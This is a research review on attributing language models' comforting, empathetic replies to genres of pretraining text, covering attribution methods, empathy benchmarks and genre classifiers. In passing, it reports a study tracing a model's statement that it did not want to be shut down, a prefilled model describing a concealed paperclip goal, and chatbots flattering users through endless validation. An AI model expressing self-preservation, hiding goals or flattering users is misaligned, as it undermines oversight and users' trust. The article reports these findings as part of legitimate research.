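# Tracing empathy and emotional support in language models to genres of pretraining text

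## What it means to trace a behaviour to its training text

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from an enormous body of existing text, called its training corpus. Some researchers try to connect what a model does with the parts of the corpus that taught it. Here, the behaviour is the warmth with which these models tend to answer people in distress, and the parts of the corpus are genres, such as novels, memoirs and forum threads, which differ in form and purpose.

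When a user writes that their dog died this morning after fourteen years together, and that they don't know what to do with all his things, a typical model says it is sorry and acknowledges how long fourteen years is before discussing the bed and the leash. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave this message to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured its internal activity just before the reply began. They were looking at emotion vectors, which are directions in that activity that correspond to emotion concepts. Messages about loss increased activity along the "sad" vector. Activity along the "loving" vector rose in all twelve test scenarios, including one about a burglar and one about a colleague who steals credit. The researchers think this fits a general tendency towards empathetic replies. No published study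 seems to have shown what in training produces that tendency for open-ended comfort of this kind. The closest work covers related tasks, such as multiple-choice questions about social situations. It is therefore useful to specify what would count as an answer.

### How a model learns, and why feelings help it predict

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, the model reads a document and at every point assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures how badly the model predicted the token that came next. It is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If a story continues with "cried" and the model had given that word a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6, and at 0.99 it is close to zero. The loss on a document is the average over its tokens.

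A model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. With each batch of text, training nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Each document therefore changes the model through its gradient, which is why many tracing methods compare gradients.

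*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gradient contains a factor of 1 − *p*, so a token that the model already predicts with confidence yields almost no gradient. The paper demonstrates the resulting problem on invented facts, but the same problem presumably affects stock condolences. A finished model already predicts "loss" after "so sorry for your", so the countless texts containing that phrase would barely register, whether or not the model learned it from them.

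Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any document it is given. A base model can already act as a crude assistant if the document looks like a dialogue between a user and a character labelled "Assistant". Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters so that the Assistant's replies suit the developer. It uses example conversations, comparisons between better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists the full training data of one version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Post-training accounts for 1.6 billion of the about 4.6 trillion tokens, or less than 0.05%.

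The comfort need not come from pretraining, since a small amount of text aimed at a behaviour can have a large effect. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* states that the company trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, but it also argues that human-like behaviour is the default and would be hard to avoid. Both explanations could apply to the reply about the dog.

Representing feelings helps a model predict text, because much text is written by or about people, and what people do next depends on what they believe, want and feel. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a short story co-written with the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been pursuing it himself, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, a writer has to keep track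 of what Linda doesn't know and what David wants. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) makes the same point about emotion. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and a guilty character makes different choices from one who feels vindicated, so a model that represents the anger or the guilt will better predict what follows.

That argument is about what training rewards, and some evidence suggests that models do respond to the reward. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message in which a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, then varied only the dose. As the dose climbed to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector rose and the "calm" vector fell. The model evidently represented what the situation meant for the person.

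The argument gives a reason to look in pretraining text, but no reason to prefer fiction over other genres, because understanding anger helps a model predict a complaint to an airline just as it helps it predict a novel. It also doesn't show that a model will be kind, since writing a swindler who preys on widows takes as much understanding of grief as writing a comforting friend.

### Four meanings of "it comes from fiction"

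Someone who says that the reply about the dog comes from fiction might be making any of these claims:

1. The reply copies a passage from a story.
2. Fiction taught the model the skill of recognising grief and knowing what helps.
3. Fiction supplied the kind of character who uses that skill to comfort people.
4. Without fiction in its training, the model would not comfort people.

These can come apart, and each needs its own evidence.

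Copying is the easiest to check if the corpus is available. OLMoTrace finds long, unusual stretches of a model's response that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them, which takes about four and a half seconds for an average response. In one demonstration, a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace found the line "I'm going on an adventure" in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues warn that such matches do not show that the document caused the output. This warning is especially important for condolences because their wording is conventional. The same sentence of sympathy may occur in a novel, a thousand forum threads and a funeral director's website, so finding it in the novel is very weak evidence that the novel influenced the model.

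Copying also seems to be a poor explanation of what models generally do. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to the moral reasoning of an OLMo 2 model and found little verbatim overlap with the training data, most of it in the explanations rather than the final decisions. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reported which training passages most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages shared phrases with the statement, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For a 52-billion-parameter model, they shared themes with it, such as survival and human-like emotion in machines. Neither study examined comfort, but copying is unlikely to explain a large model's reply to a bereaved user either.

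Showing that fiction supplied the *skill* requires a test of the skill itself and evidence that performance on it depends more on fiction than on a comparable amount of other text. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* They estimated the influence of some 5.7 million documents on a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about social situations, then tested the estimates by making the model forget selected documents. But these questions measure social reasoning, and a model that does well on them could still fail to comfort the bereaved user, for example by answering with a list of pet charities.

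Watching a skill appear during training is weaker evidence. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked OLMo 2 on false-belief tests, which involve predicting what someone will do when they believe something untrue, and found that performance on false-belief and true-belief questions diverged during pretraining. This links the change to a stage of training but not to a genre, since the model is trained on all the genres at once. The study calls for pretraining on curated data that leaves out the standard test formats.

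The claim about character is about how the Assistant tends to use what the model knows. The right experiment to test it changes the characters in the training text, holds the model's skill roughly fixed, and checks whether the Assistant behaves differently. Marks and colleagues describe a suggestive result from Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen only descriptions of Pangolin and no examples of its responses. But those descriptions referred to the assistant by name. Whether the Assistant also takes on traits from other characters, such as a gentle veterinarian in a novel, is a harder question.

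Sometimes the content of a behaviour shows what kind of text it came from. When researchers began a response from Claude Opus 4 with words about concealing a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues rightly find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged that goal. The content of a comforting response doesn't identify its source in this way, because kind people appear in every genre that has people in it.

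The last claim, *dependence*, is that the behaviour would be missing without fiction. It is the strongest of the four and seems to be the one people most often have in mind. It may well be false even if the model did learn the skill from fiction. If memoirs and support forums contain the same lessons, a model trained without novels could learn the skill from them. Only a comparison with a model trained without fiction can show whether the claim is true.

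### With the genre and without it

This comparison gives the standard definition of attribution. Let *B* be some measurement of the behaviour, for instance the average score that judges give to a model's replies to a fixed set of distressed messages. Then:

effect of fiction = *B*(model trained on the whole corpus) − *B*(model trained on the corpus without fiction)

A positive number means that fiction raised the behaviour, and a negative number means that fiction lowered it. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this form for image generators. Its groups are artistic styles or classes of object, and its measurement is how well a model accounts for a given picture. It calls the direct way of computing a group's effect leave-one-group-out retraining.

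The formula leaves several choices open. Removing fiction without replacing it also reduces the amount of training text, while replacing it with news makes the result a comparison between fiction and news. One can measure the two base models, or give both the same post-training and measure the resulting Assistants. The answers may differ, because post-training could restore comforting behaviour that was lost when fiction was removed. Two training runs also differ a little by chance even on identical data, so a small effect can't be interpreted without repeated runs. Someone also has to decide what counts as fiction. Murata and colleagues assume that every item belongs to exactly one group, which is awkward for an autobiographical novel or a short story posted on a forum.

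The effects of removing different genres need not add up. In a made-up example, removing only novels or only memoirs lowers the judges' score by 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 0.8, because either genre can teach most of what the other does. Murata and colleagues give a general explanation, which is that groups of data interact through the representations they share. Redundancy also makes estimates that need less compute less reliable, and comfort must be among the most redundantly taught things in any corpus of human writing. When Yu and colleagues raised the number of documents teaching each invented fact from one to fifty, a leading method's success at finding the right documents fell from about 90% to under 10%.

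*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of its larger model, with 32 billion parameters, at about 56 days on 1,024 chips, or $2.75 million. At that rate, one full run plus one for each of 24 genres would cost about $69 million, before any repeats.

Researchers therefore use approximations. An influence score is a signed estimate, usually computed from gradients, of how giving one document more weight in training would change the model's behaviour on a chosen example, called the query. Researchers can compute these scores for millions of documents, but the scores are associations, as Matlin and colleagues stress, and they estimate the effect of a small change in weight rather than the removal of a whole genre, as in the definition above. Ablation tests removal directly by training the model again without some of the data, but in practice this is feasible mainly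 for small models. Unlearning trains the finished model to become worse at predicting chosen texts, in the hope that the result resembles a model that never saw them. On a small set of images, Murata and colleagues found their version roughly a hundred times faster than retraining. Continued pretraining trains a finished base model on more raw text of one kind. If a model becomes more comforting after further training on novels, this shows that novels can produce comfort, but not whether they produced it in the original model.

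### Why the corpus has to be open

Almost all of this requires the training text itself, because one cannot compute a document's gradient, remove it or search it for a phrase without having it. The companies behind the best-known models do not release that text. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 41, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all publish their models' parameters, or "weights", averaged 30. With the weights, an outsider can probe a model's internal activity but cannot find out which documents produced it. Only Anthropic could trace Claude's reply about the dog through Claude's training corpus.

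This is why a few fully open models are important, OLMo 3 in particular. Ettinger and colleagues released the exact mix of text used in pretraining, about 6 trillion tokens, and the 9-trillion-token pool they drew it from. They also released the post-training data, the code, the training logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers with less computing power can use a sample mix of 150 billion tokens. Matlin and colleagues chose OLMo 3 over other open candidates because it had the most thorough evaluation methods.

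The open models are smaller than the largest commercial ones, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Anthropic found that influence grows more abstract as models get larger, so results from the open models may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

OLMo 3 also complicates the division of training into two stages. Between pretraining on the main data mix and post-training, its developers added a stage of 100 billion tokens called midtraining, in which they deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The finished base model was therefore trained partly on text meant to shape an assistant. To find out what novels and forums contributed before midtraining, researchers need an earlier checkpoint, which is available for OLMo 3.

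## Turning empathy and support into something measurable

To compare a model trained on fiction with one trained without it, researchers need a number for the behaviour, *B* in the definition above. Comforting someone draws on several abilities, so asking how comforting a model is doesn't produce that number. When a user writes that their dog died after fourteen years, the model has to recognise grief, although the message never uses the word. It has to reason about that grief and see, for instance, that it is too soon to mention a new puppy. It has to write a reply that shows this understanding. If the conversation continues, it also has to help, which may mean asking a question now and saving practical advice for later.

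A model might learn these abilities from different kinds of text. Any text that names feelings could teach recognition, and stories that follow people through the consequences of their actions could teach the reasoning. To learn the wording, a model probably needs text in which someone addresses a person in distress, as on support forums. Long supportive conversations seem scarcer. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) noted that existing collections from social media and forums held only single exchanges or very short conversations. The links between abilities and sources are guesses, but they are a good reason to test each ability separately.

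### Questions with a right answer

Recognition and reasoning are the easiest to score, because a test can offer fixed answers. *SOCIAL IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) presents 37,588 questions about everyday situations, each with three possible answers. In one, Kai fetches Carson's tools because Carson can't get them, and the model must choose whether Carson will feel grateful, inconvenienced or angry. Only 21% of the questions are about reactions like this. The largest group, 29%, is about what someone will want to do next, and the rest cover motives, character, and what came before or after an event. Results on SocialIQA, including the attribution results of Matlin and colleagues, are therefore mostly about social reasoning and only partly about feelings.

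The wrong answers are the hardest part of such a test to write. If they differ from the right ones in tone or length, a model can succeed without understanding anything. Crowdworkers wrote some wrong answers to match the right ones in topic, length and style. They produced others by correctly answering a different question about the same situation, so "have slippery hands" might appear as an answer to what Alex will do *after* spilling the food. Even so, the best model of the time scored 45.5% when it saw only the three answers, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Given the situation and question as well, it scored 66%, while people scored 87%.

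Later tests require harder judgements. *MICA* (2026) describes EmoBench as a set of 400 handmade questions, some of which require the model to identify the most effective response to a difficult situation. The model picks this response from a list, which is different from writing one.

### Wording a caring reply

Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, built the EmpatheticDialogues dataset by hiring 810 crowdworkers to hold 24,850 short conversations. In each conversation, one worker described an experience that matched one of 32 emotions, and another replied without seeing the emotion. The researchers asked people to rate models' replies from 1 to 5 for how well they showed understanding of the speaker's feelings. A model trained only on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations scored 2.31. When a speaker mentioned that someone had come to the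 door with a gun, it replied that it wasn't sure whether this was a joke. About an hour of further training on EmpatheticDialogues raised the score to 3.25, compared with 4.19 for human replies.

The same researchers built a model that selects a reply from a list instead of composing one. After training on Reddit alone, it scored 2.82 when it chose among Reddit comments and 3.45 when it chose among replies from EmpatheticDialogues, with the same parameters in both cases. Much of the gain may come from the EmpatheticDialogues replies, since even one chosen at random would tend to be kind. Still, the rating of a model's wording can evidently rise a good deal while its grasp of feelings stays the same.

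A single rating also hides what the reply did to earn it. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, trained eight crowdworkers to rate 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and the peer-support site TalkLife. They scored three things from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong):

- **Emotional reactions** express the writer's own warmth or concern. "Everything will be fine" scores 1 and "I feel really sad for you" scores 2.
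- **Interpretations** show an understanding of the other person. "I understand how you feel" scores 1, while naming the feeling, or describing a similar experience of one's own, scores 2.
- **Explorations** ask about what the person hasn't said. "What happened?" scores 1 and "Are you feeling alone right now?" scores 2.

A reply that only gives advice scores zero on all three. Of the 3,081 Reddit replies, 43% contained a strong interpretation but only 5% a strong emotional reaction, and two thirds had no emotional reaction. If that sample is typical, a model trained on Reddit's support forums learns from many replies that show understanding but few that explicitly express tenderness.

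### Helping over a conversation

None of these scores measures whether the person felt better. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried to measure that with ESConv, a set of 1,053 conversations between people with a real problem and crowdworkers trained to support them. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed the training. The researchers treat empathy as one component of support, and divide a conversation into exploring the problem, comforting the person and moving towards action. Supporters labelled each message with a strategy. Questions made up 21% of messages, affirmation and reassurance 16%, suggestions 16%, self-disclosure 9% and reflection of feelings 8%. The rest were restatement, information or other.

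The help-seekers' average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14 on a five-point scale. Reduced distress was also one of the criteria for keeping a conversation, so the drop probably overstates what a typical conversation achieved. A comparison of two models gives better evidence about whether the timing of strategies matters. People chatted with a model that had learned from ESConv when to use each strategy, and with one that chose strategies at random in the same overall proportions. They preferred the first model's support in 56 of 100 comparisons and the random one's in 36.

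Newer tests replace the person seeking help with another model. *MICA* describes one called EMPA, in which the tested model has up to 45 turns to calm a simulated user and fails if the user's state worsens for five turns in a row. *EmoHarbor* (2026) also uses simulated users and reports that models have solid basic conversational skills but fail to provide effective support. Simulated users make long tests easier to run, but the relief they express is only a prediction of what a person would feel.

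Another problem with using ESConv and EmpatheticDialogues for tracing is that copies of them are very likely in later training corpora. Both datasets are public and widely used to train supportive chatbots. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 146 studies of such systems, treats work based on ESConv as a separate category. If a model was trained on these copies, a tracing method could identify the test itself as the source of the model's empathy.

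### Models that are good at one and poor at another

Recent results suggest that these abilities don't always rise and fall together, so a test of one may not stand in for the rest. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 items in English and Chinese. It scored recognition and reasoning by percentage correct, and dialogue by Elo rating, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a ranking. GPT-5 got 54% of the English questions right, second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but came eighth in English dialogue. Kimi K2 came first in English dialogue with 47% of the questions right. In dialogue, GPT-5 tended to acknowledge a feeling briefly and then list solutions. It ranked second at helping the user manage an emotion and last at sounding natural, so even dialogue involves more than one skill.

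In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 200 real conversations. Eleven people talked with models and marked, turn by turn, what they felt and how they wished the model had replied. The researchers then asked eleven models to predict these judgements. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of three replies a person would prefer, but the worst at answering yes-or-no questions about what that person wanted from the model. The models differed little in how accurately they named emotions. Because there were only eleven participants, the exact rankings may reflect those people's tastes.

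The choice of instrument can also reverse a ranking. In *HEART* (2026), human raters compared single replies written by people and by models in 300 support conversations, and GPT-5 came first. The two studies agree more about GPT-5's profile than about its rank, since its lowest score in *HEART* was again for sounding like a thoughtful human. *HEART* took its conversations from ESConv, and the original replies by ESConv's supporters came last, behind every model. Those supporters had helped people feel better over a whole conversation, but raters ranked their individual replies below those of models that had not been shown to help anyone. This is probably both because raters reward something other than what helps and because a good message in a long conversation often looks unimpressive by itself.

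### One template for comfort

What models write when they comfort people is surprisingly uniform. In April 2026 Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, broke supportive replies down into ten tactics, which they grouped under three facets of empathy:

- **Sharing the experience:** expressing emotion ("I'm so sorry"), validating the person's feelings, and empowerment, which means praising the person's strength or worth.
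- **Taking the person's perspective:** paraphrasing what they said, reappraisal (offering another way to see the situation), self-disclosure and information.
- **Concern for the person:** advice, offers of help and questions.

The first study used 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Twenty-seven writers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 wrote 303. Human coders marked the tactics phrase by phrase. A separate group of 500 people rated the replies for empathy without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71 out of 5, and the models' averages ranged from 4.14 to 4.20.

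For a second study, the researchers collected 1,000 posts from seven Reddit forums, along with each post's top-voted comment of at least 100 words. They compared these comments with 2,962 replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mark the tactics.

Each reply thus becomes a string of letters, such as P for paraphrasing and V for validation, and the researchers searched for a pattern that fits as many strings as possible. The longest version of their template is:

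`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

Brackets mean "any of these", a plus sign means "one or more", and a question mark means "optional". The reply may open with an expression of emotion (X). It then paraphrases and validates, may add empowerment (E), and moves on to advice (A), information (I) and more paraphrasing. After that it alternates between reassurance, which can include reappraisal (R), and advice. A reply that stops earlier in the template also counts.

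| Writer | Replies that fit | Share of a fitting reply that the template covers |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology graduates | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Top-voted Reddit comments | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 59.9% | 81.1% |

The researchers fitted the template to the first study, so the lower four rows are the fairer test. The gap there is still enormous.

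Redditors talked about their own experiences in 68% of their comments, while the models in the first study never did. This counts against the simplest theory that forums are the source, in which a model reproduces the typical popular reply in a support thread, though developers have an obvious reason to discourage models from inventing personal experiences. The psychology graduates came much closer to the template than the Redditors, which might suggest that the source is text by and for professional helpers, such as counselling guides. But the graduates had been told to give their best empathic response, and Gueorguieva and colleagues could not rule out that some of them used AI.

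The gap doesn't show that the template came from outside forums or outside pretraining. Six per cent of the replies on a large forum is easily enough text to learn a pattern from. A model that favours its most probable kind of reply will also vary less than the people it learned from. Post-training could then have strengthened the pattern because raters liked it. The study tested finished assistants but no base models, so it can't separate these explanations. It would help to give a base model the same posts, formatted as forum threads, and count its tactics before and after post-training.

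There are also smaller doubts about the size of the gap. Top-voted comments of 100 words or more are not typical of Reddit. The automatic marking was also only moderately accurate. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.70 but fell to 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal. The researchers checked it on the replies from the first study, which are tidier than Reddit comments. Such errors are unlikely to have turned similar rates into 6% and 60%, but they may well have exaggerated the difference.

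### What people express, and what judges reward

People who feel empathy don't necessarily put it into words. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment called Lend an Ear, in which 968 people comforted a language model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or a parent. The 2,904 conversations contain 33,938 messages, half of them written by people. A model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six behaviours. The total adds the scores for encouraging the person to say more, validating emotions and showing understanding, then subtracts those for giving unsolicited advice, talking about oneself and dismissing emotions.

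Participants' descriptions of themselves as empathetic people predicted at most 0.4% of the variation in these scores. After their conversations, 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", and the judge agreed for 9%. Personal feedback from an AI coach raised the total by about one standard deviation, so people could learn the form of empathy quickly. A genre with sincere and caring authors, such as memoirs or forum posts, may therefore still contain few examples of the wording that readers recognise as caring.

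Kumar and colleagues tested whether the judge merely prefers its own conventions by showing 150 people pairs of conversations and asking which would make someone feel more heard. When the judge's totals differed by one point, people picked the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. At five points they picked it 73% of the time, and at ten points 93%. The judge is therefore useful for large differences but not for tiny ones. *HEART* found a similar level of agreement, with model judges matching human choices in 79% of comparisons, about as often as humans matched each other. When people were divided, agreement fell to 61%, and the models tended to prefer warm replies that could have been written to anyone.

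More fundamentally, the instruments define good support differently. Advice is a necessary stage of support in ESConv, earns nothing on Sharma and colleagues' scale, and loses points in Lend an Ear if nobody asked for it. Describing one's own similar experience, as Redditors often do, earns top marks for interpretation on Sharma and colleagues' scale but loses points in Lend an Ear if it shifts attention away from the other person. A tracing study could therefore find that forum threads raise or lower a model's empathy, depending only on which definition it adopted.

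### Building a target that can be traced

Most attribution methods need a target that is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so that they can compute its gradient. A convenient one is the difference between the log-probabilities of two replies that the researcher has written in advance. Call the user's message *x*, the supportive reply *y*⁺ and the dismissive reply *y*⁻:

*f* = log P(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log P(*y*⁻ | *x*)

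The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the message and the tokens before it. For the message about the dog, the replies might be:

- **Supportive:** "I'm so sorry. Fourteen years is a long time to love someone."
- **Dismissive:** "It was only a dog. You can get another one next week."

Each reply has twelve words. Suppose each also has twelve tokens, and a model gives the supportive reply a log-probability of −18.0 and the dismissive one −26.4. Then *f* = 8.4, which makes the supportive reply about 4,400 times as probable (*e* to the power 8.4). If a model trained without fiction gave −19.0 and −26.4, its *f* would be 7.4, and the effect of fiction would be 8.4 − 7.4 = 1.0. Subtracting one reply's log-probability from the other's largely cancels out whatever makes both more probable, such as better English or more text about dogs.

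The subtraction can also mislead. If the model without fiction had given −18.0 and −25.4, the effect would again be 1.0, even though fiction would have left the probability of the comforting reply unchanged and only made the dismissive reply less likely. Researchers should therefore report the two terms separately, especially when they use gradients. Condolences to which a finished assistant already assigns high probability yield almost no gradient, so most of the gradient of *f* may come from the dismissive reply. A search for documents that encourage comforting replies may then return mainly documents about rudeness.

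Length is the simplest confound. At an average log-probability of −1.5 per token, a twelve-token reply has a total of −18 and a forty-token reply has −60, however kind either is. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this penalty but favours replies padded with predictable phrases, so it is better to compare replies of matched length.

Politeness is harder to remove. The dismissive reply above is also blunt, so a model could prefer the other one just because it is more polite. Lv and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks for not separating politeness from a real grasp of feelings. The remedy is to write supportive and dismissive replies in both polite and blunt versions, including a polite dismissal ("Thank you for letting me know. Pets are, of course, easily replaced.") and blunt support ("Oh hell, fourteen years. That's brutal."), and check that the model prefers the supportive reply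 in both tones.

Agreement with the user is the confound most likely to do harm. Supportive replies usually take the user's side, so a target built from ordinary examples may measure flattery instead. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that a chatbot that endlessly validates its user looks much like an empathetic one. The examples therefore need to include messages a caring friend would object to, such as one from someone who plans to quit their job tonight by insulting the whole office. In this case, the supportive reply acknowledges the anger but argues against the plan, while the dismissive reply encourages it.

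SocialIQA's method of choosing wrong answers suggests another control, which replaces the dismissive reply with a warm one written for somebody else, such as condolences for a lost job. A model that merely favors warm language should score the two replies about equally. The comparison therefore tests whether the model favors replies that fit the person's situation, rather than the generic sympathy that model judges tend to overrate.

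Even carefully chosen pairs of replies don't show what a model will write on its own. A model may assign a higher probability to the supportive reply than to the dismissive one but write neither, and instead give a numbered list of pet cemeteries to someone whose pet has died. The alternative is to let the model write freely and have a judge score the result. This is closer to the behaviour people care about, and it can cover a whole conversation. It works well for ablation, which only requires scoring two finished models. It is harder to use with gradients, because a small change in the parameters changes which replies the model writes but not the judge's score for any given reply. Reinforcement learning handles this by sampling many replies and weighting the gradient of each reply's log-probability by its score, but the estimate is noisy and takes far more computation than a fixed pair.

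The third option is to look inside the model using a persona vector, which is like an emotion vector but represents a character trait. If *h* is the activity just before the reply and *v* is a unit vector for warmth, the projection *h* · *v* measures how strongly warmth is present. This measure is smooth, needs no scripted reply and doesn't depend directly on length. But it measures a representation, which the reply may not reflect. The "loving" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose even when the user described a burglar. Comparing models is also risky, because a model trained without fiction may represent warmth along a different direction. The projection onto the old vector could then fall even if the model represents warmth just as strongly.

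## Sorting training text into fiction, memoir, forum dialogue and other genres

To measure what fiction contributes, researchers first have to identify it in the training text so they can remove it. This was simpler when developers assembled training corpora from named collections such as Wikipedia, Reddit and BookCorpus, because they could leave one out. Most training text now comes from crawls of the open web, where pages aren't labeled as novel chapters, support threads or advertisements.

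Letting an algorithm group similar pages does little to separate genres. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (*Organize the Web*, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 clusters this way and compared the clusters with labels for subject and for form. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match), the clusters scored about 0.46 against subject and 0.13 against form. Such an algorithm would tend to put a short story about a sick dog with a vet's advice page, so people have to define the genres themselves.

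### Labels for subject and form

Wettig and colleagues' system, WebOrganizer, labels each page with one of 24 topics, based on its subject, and one of 24 formats, based on its style, purpose and venue. An encyclopedia article and a support thread on depression would share the topic Health, but the article's format would be Knowledge Article and the thread's would be Comment Section. Combining the topics and formats gives 576 bins.

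To write the definitions, the researchers studied existing web directories, had a large model (Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters) label sample pages, and revised the categories that proved hard to apply. For example, models had difficulty distinguishing comment sections from discussion forums on some pages, so the researchers merged the two categories. Running such a large model on a whole corpus would be extremely expensive, so they trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to imitate its labels.

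The classifier assigned the same topic as the large model to 93.5% of test pages and the same format to 91.8%. Agreement fell to 87.1% for the least reliable topic label and 80.5% for the least reliable format label. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because Wettig and colleagues counted only pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident, which excluded about a fifth of the pages for formats. They also measure agreement with another model rather than with human readers.

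Classification errors affect rare genres most. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 pages are creative writing, and a classifier finds 18 of them but also labels 5 of the other 980 as creative writing. It is right about 99.3% of the pages, yet 5 of the 23 pages it calls creative writing, more than a fifth, are something else.

### Registers and named sources

Linguists have an older way of dividing text, by register, which means nearly the same as genre. A register is a variety of language that goes with a situation, such as giving instructions or chatting in a forum. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on each main register in a large, register-labeled English web corpus. The scheme has nine main registers and 25 subregisters. A page gets every register label that scores above 0.4, so unlike in WebOrganizer, it can have several labels or none.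 A recipe that opens with a long story about the cook's grandmother could count as both Narrative and How-to-Instructions. According to Myntti and colleagues, earlier classifiers of this kind came close to human performance.

That flexibility suits mixed pages, but the main registers poorly match the genres that matter here. Interactive Discussion covers forums and holds about 314 billion tokens, but fiction and memoir have no main register of their own. The Narrative register typically contains news and blogs, and news probably accounts for most of its 545 billion tokens, so a result about Narrative text is weak evidence about novels.

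The third kind of label is the source of a text, such as Reddit or Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Source labels need no classifier, so they have no classification errors. But they are crude, since Gutenberg has memoirs, sermons and cookbooks as well as novels.

### Where the three genres end up

The table shows where the definitions place each genre, with each format's share of Wettig and colleagues' corpus in brackets.

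| Genre | WebOrganizer formats | Closest main register | Named source | What else is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Creative Writing (1.9%) | None | Project Gutenberg | Poems, song lyrics |
| Memoir | Nonfiction Writing (6.6%), Personal Blog (22.9%), About (Personal) (1.1%) | Narrative, for blogs | None | Editorials, obituaries, opinions, hobby posts |
| Forum dialogue | Comment Section (8.3%), Q&A Forum (0.8%) | Interactive Discussion | Reddit | Comments on news, programming answers |

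Fiction is the easiest genre to find by format, but it is scattered across topics. WebOrganizer's instructions classify a story by its subject, so an excerpt from a book about a first date belongs under Social Life, not Literature.

Memoir is much harder to isolate. The definitions put memoirs under Nonfiction Writing, but that format covers only work by journalists and other professional writers. An amateur's account of her father's last year would presumably be labeled Personal Blog, the largest format. Personal "about" pages contain less memoir than their name suggests, since they mostly introduce someone, often to sell something. Removing memoir using these labels alone would mean discarding about 31% of the corpus, and most of the discarded text wouldn't be memoir.

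Genre labels don't reliably separate even memoir from invention. WebOrganizer's *FormatAnnotations Llama 3.1 8B* is a public set of web pages labeled by a smaller Llama model. It includes a blog post that describes a family walk from the dog's point of view. The model labeled it a Personal Blog with a probability of 96%.

Support forums mostly fall under Comment Section, which includes Reddit, but they are spread across topics, so no single category contains them all. A thread about a dog's death might go under Home & Hobbies, which includes pets; Health, which includes veterinary science and mental health; or Social Life, which includes family.

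### What Dolma 3 contains

Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of OLMo 3, has no separate source for books or Reddit. About 76% of it comes from web crawls and 14% from PDFs, and the rest is code, mathematics, scientific papers and a little Wikipedia. Finding fiction in it therefore depends on classifiers. Matlin and colleagues ran WebOrganizer's classifiers on the web pages and PDFs, about 1.1 billion documents, or 87% of the total once duplicates are removed.

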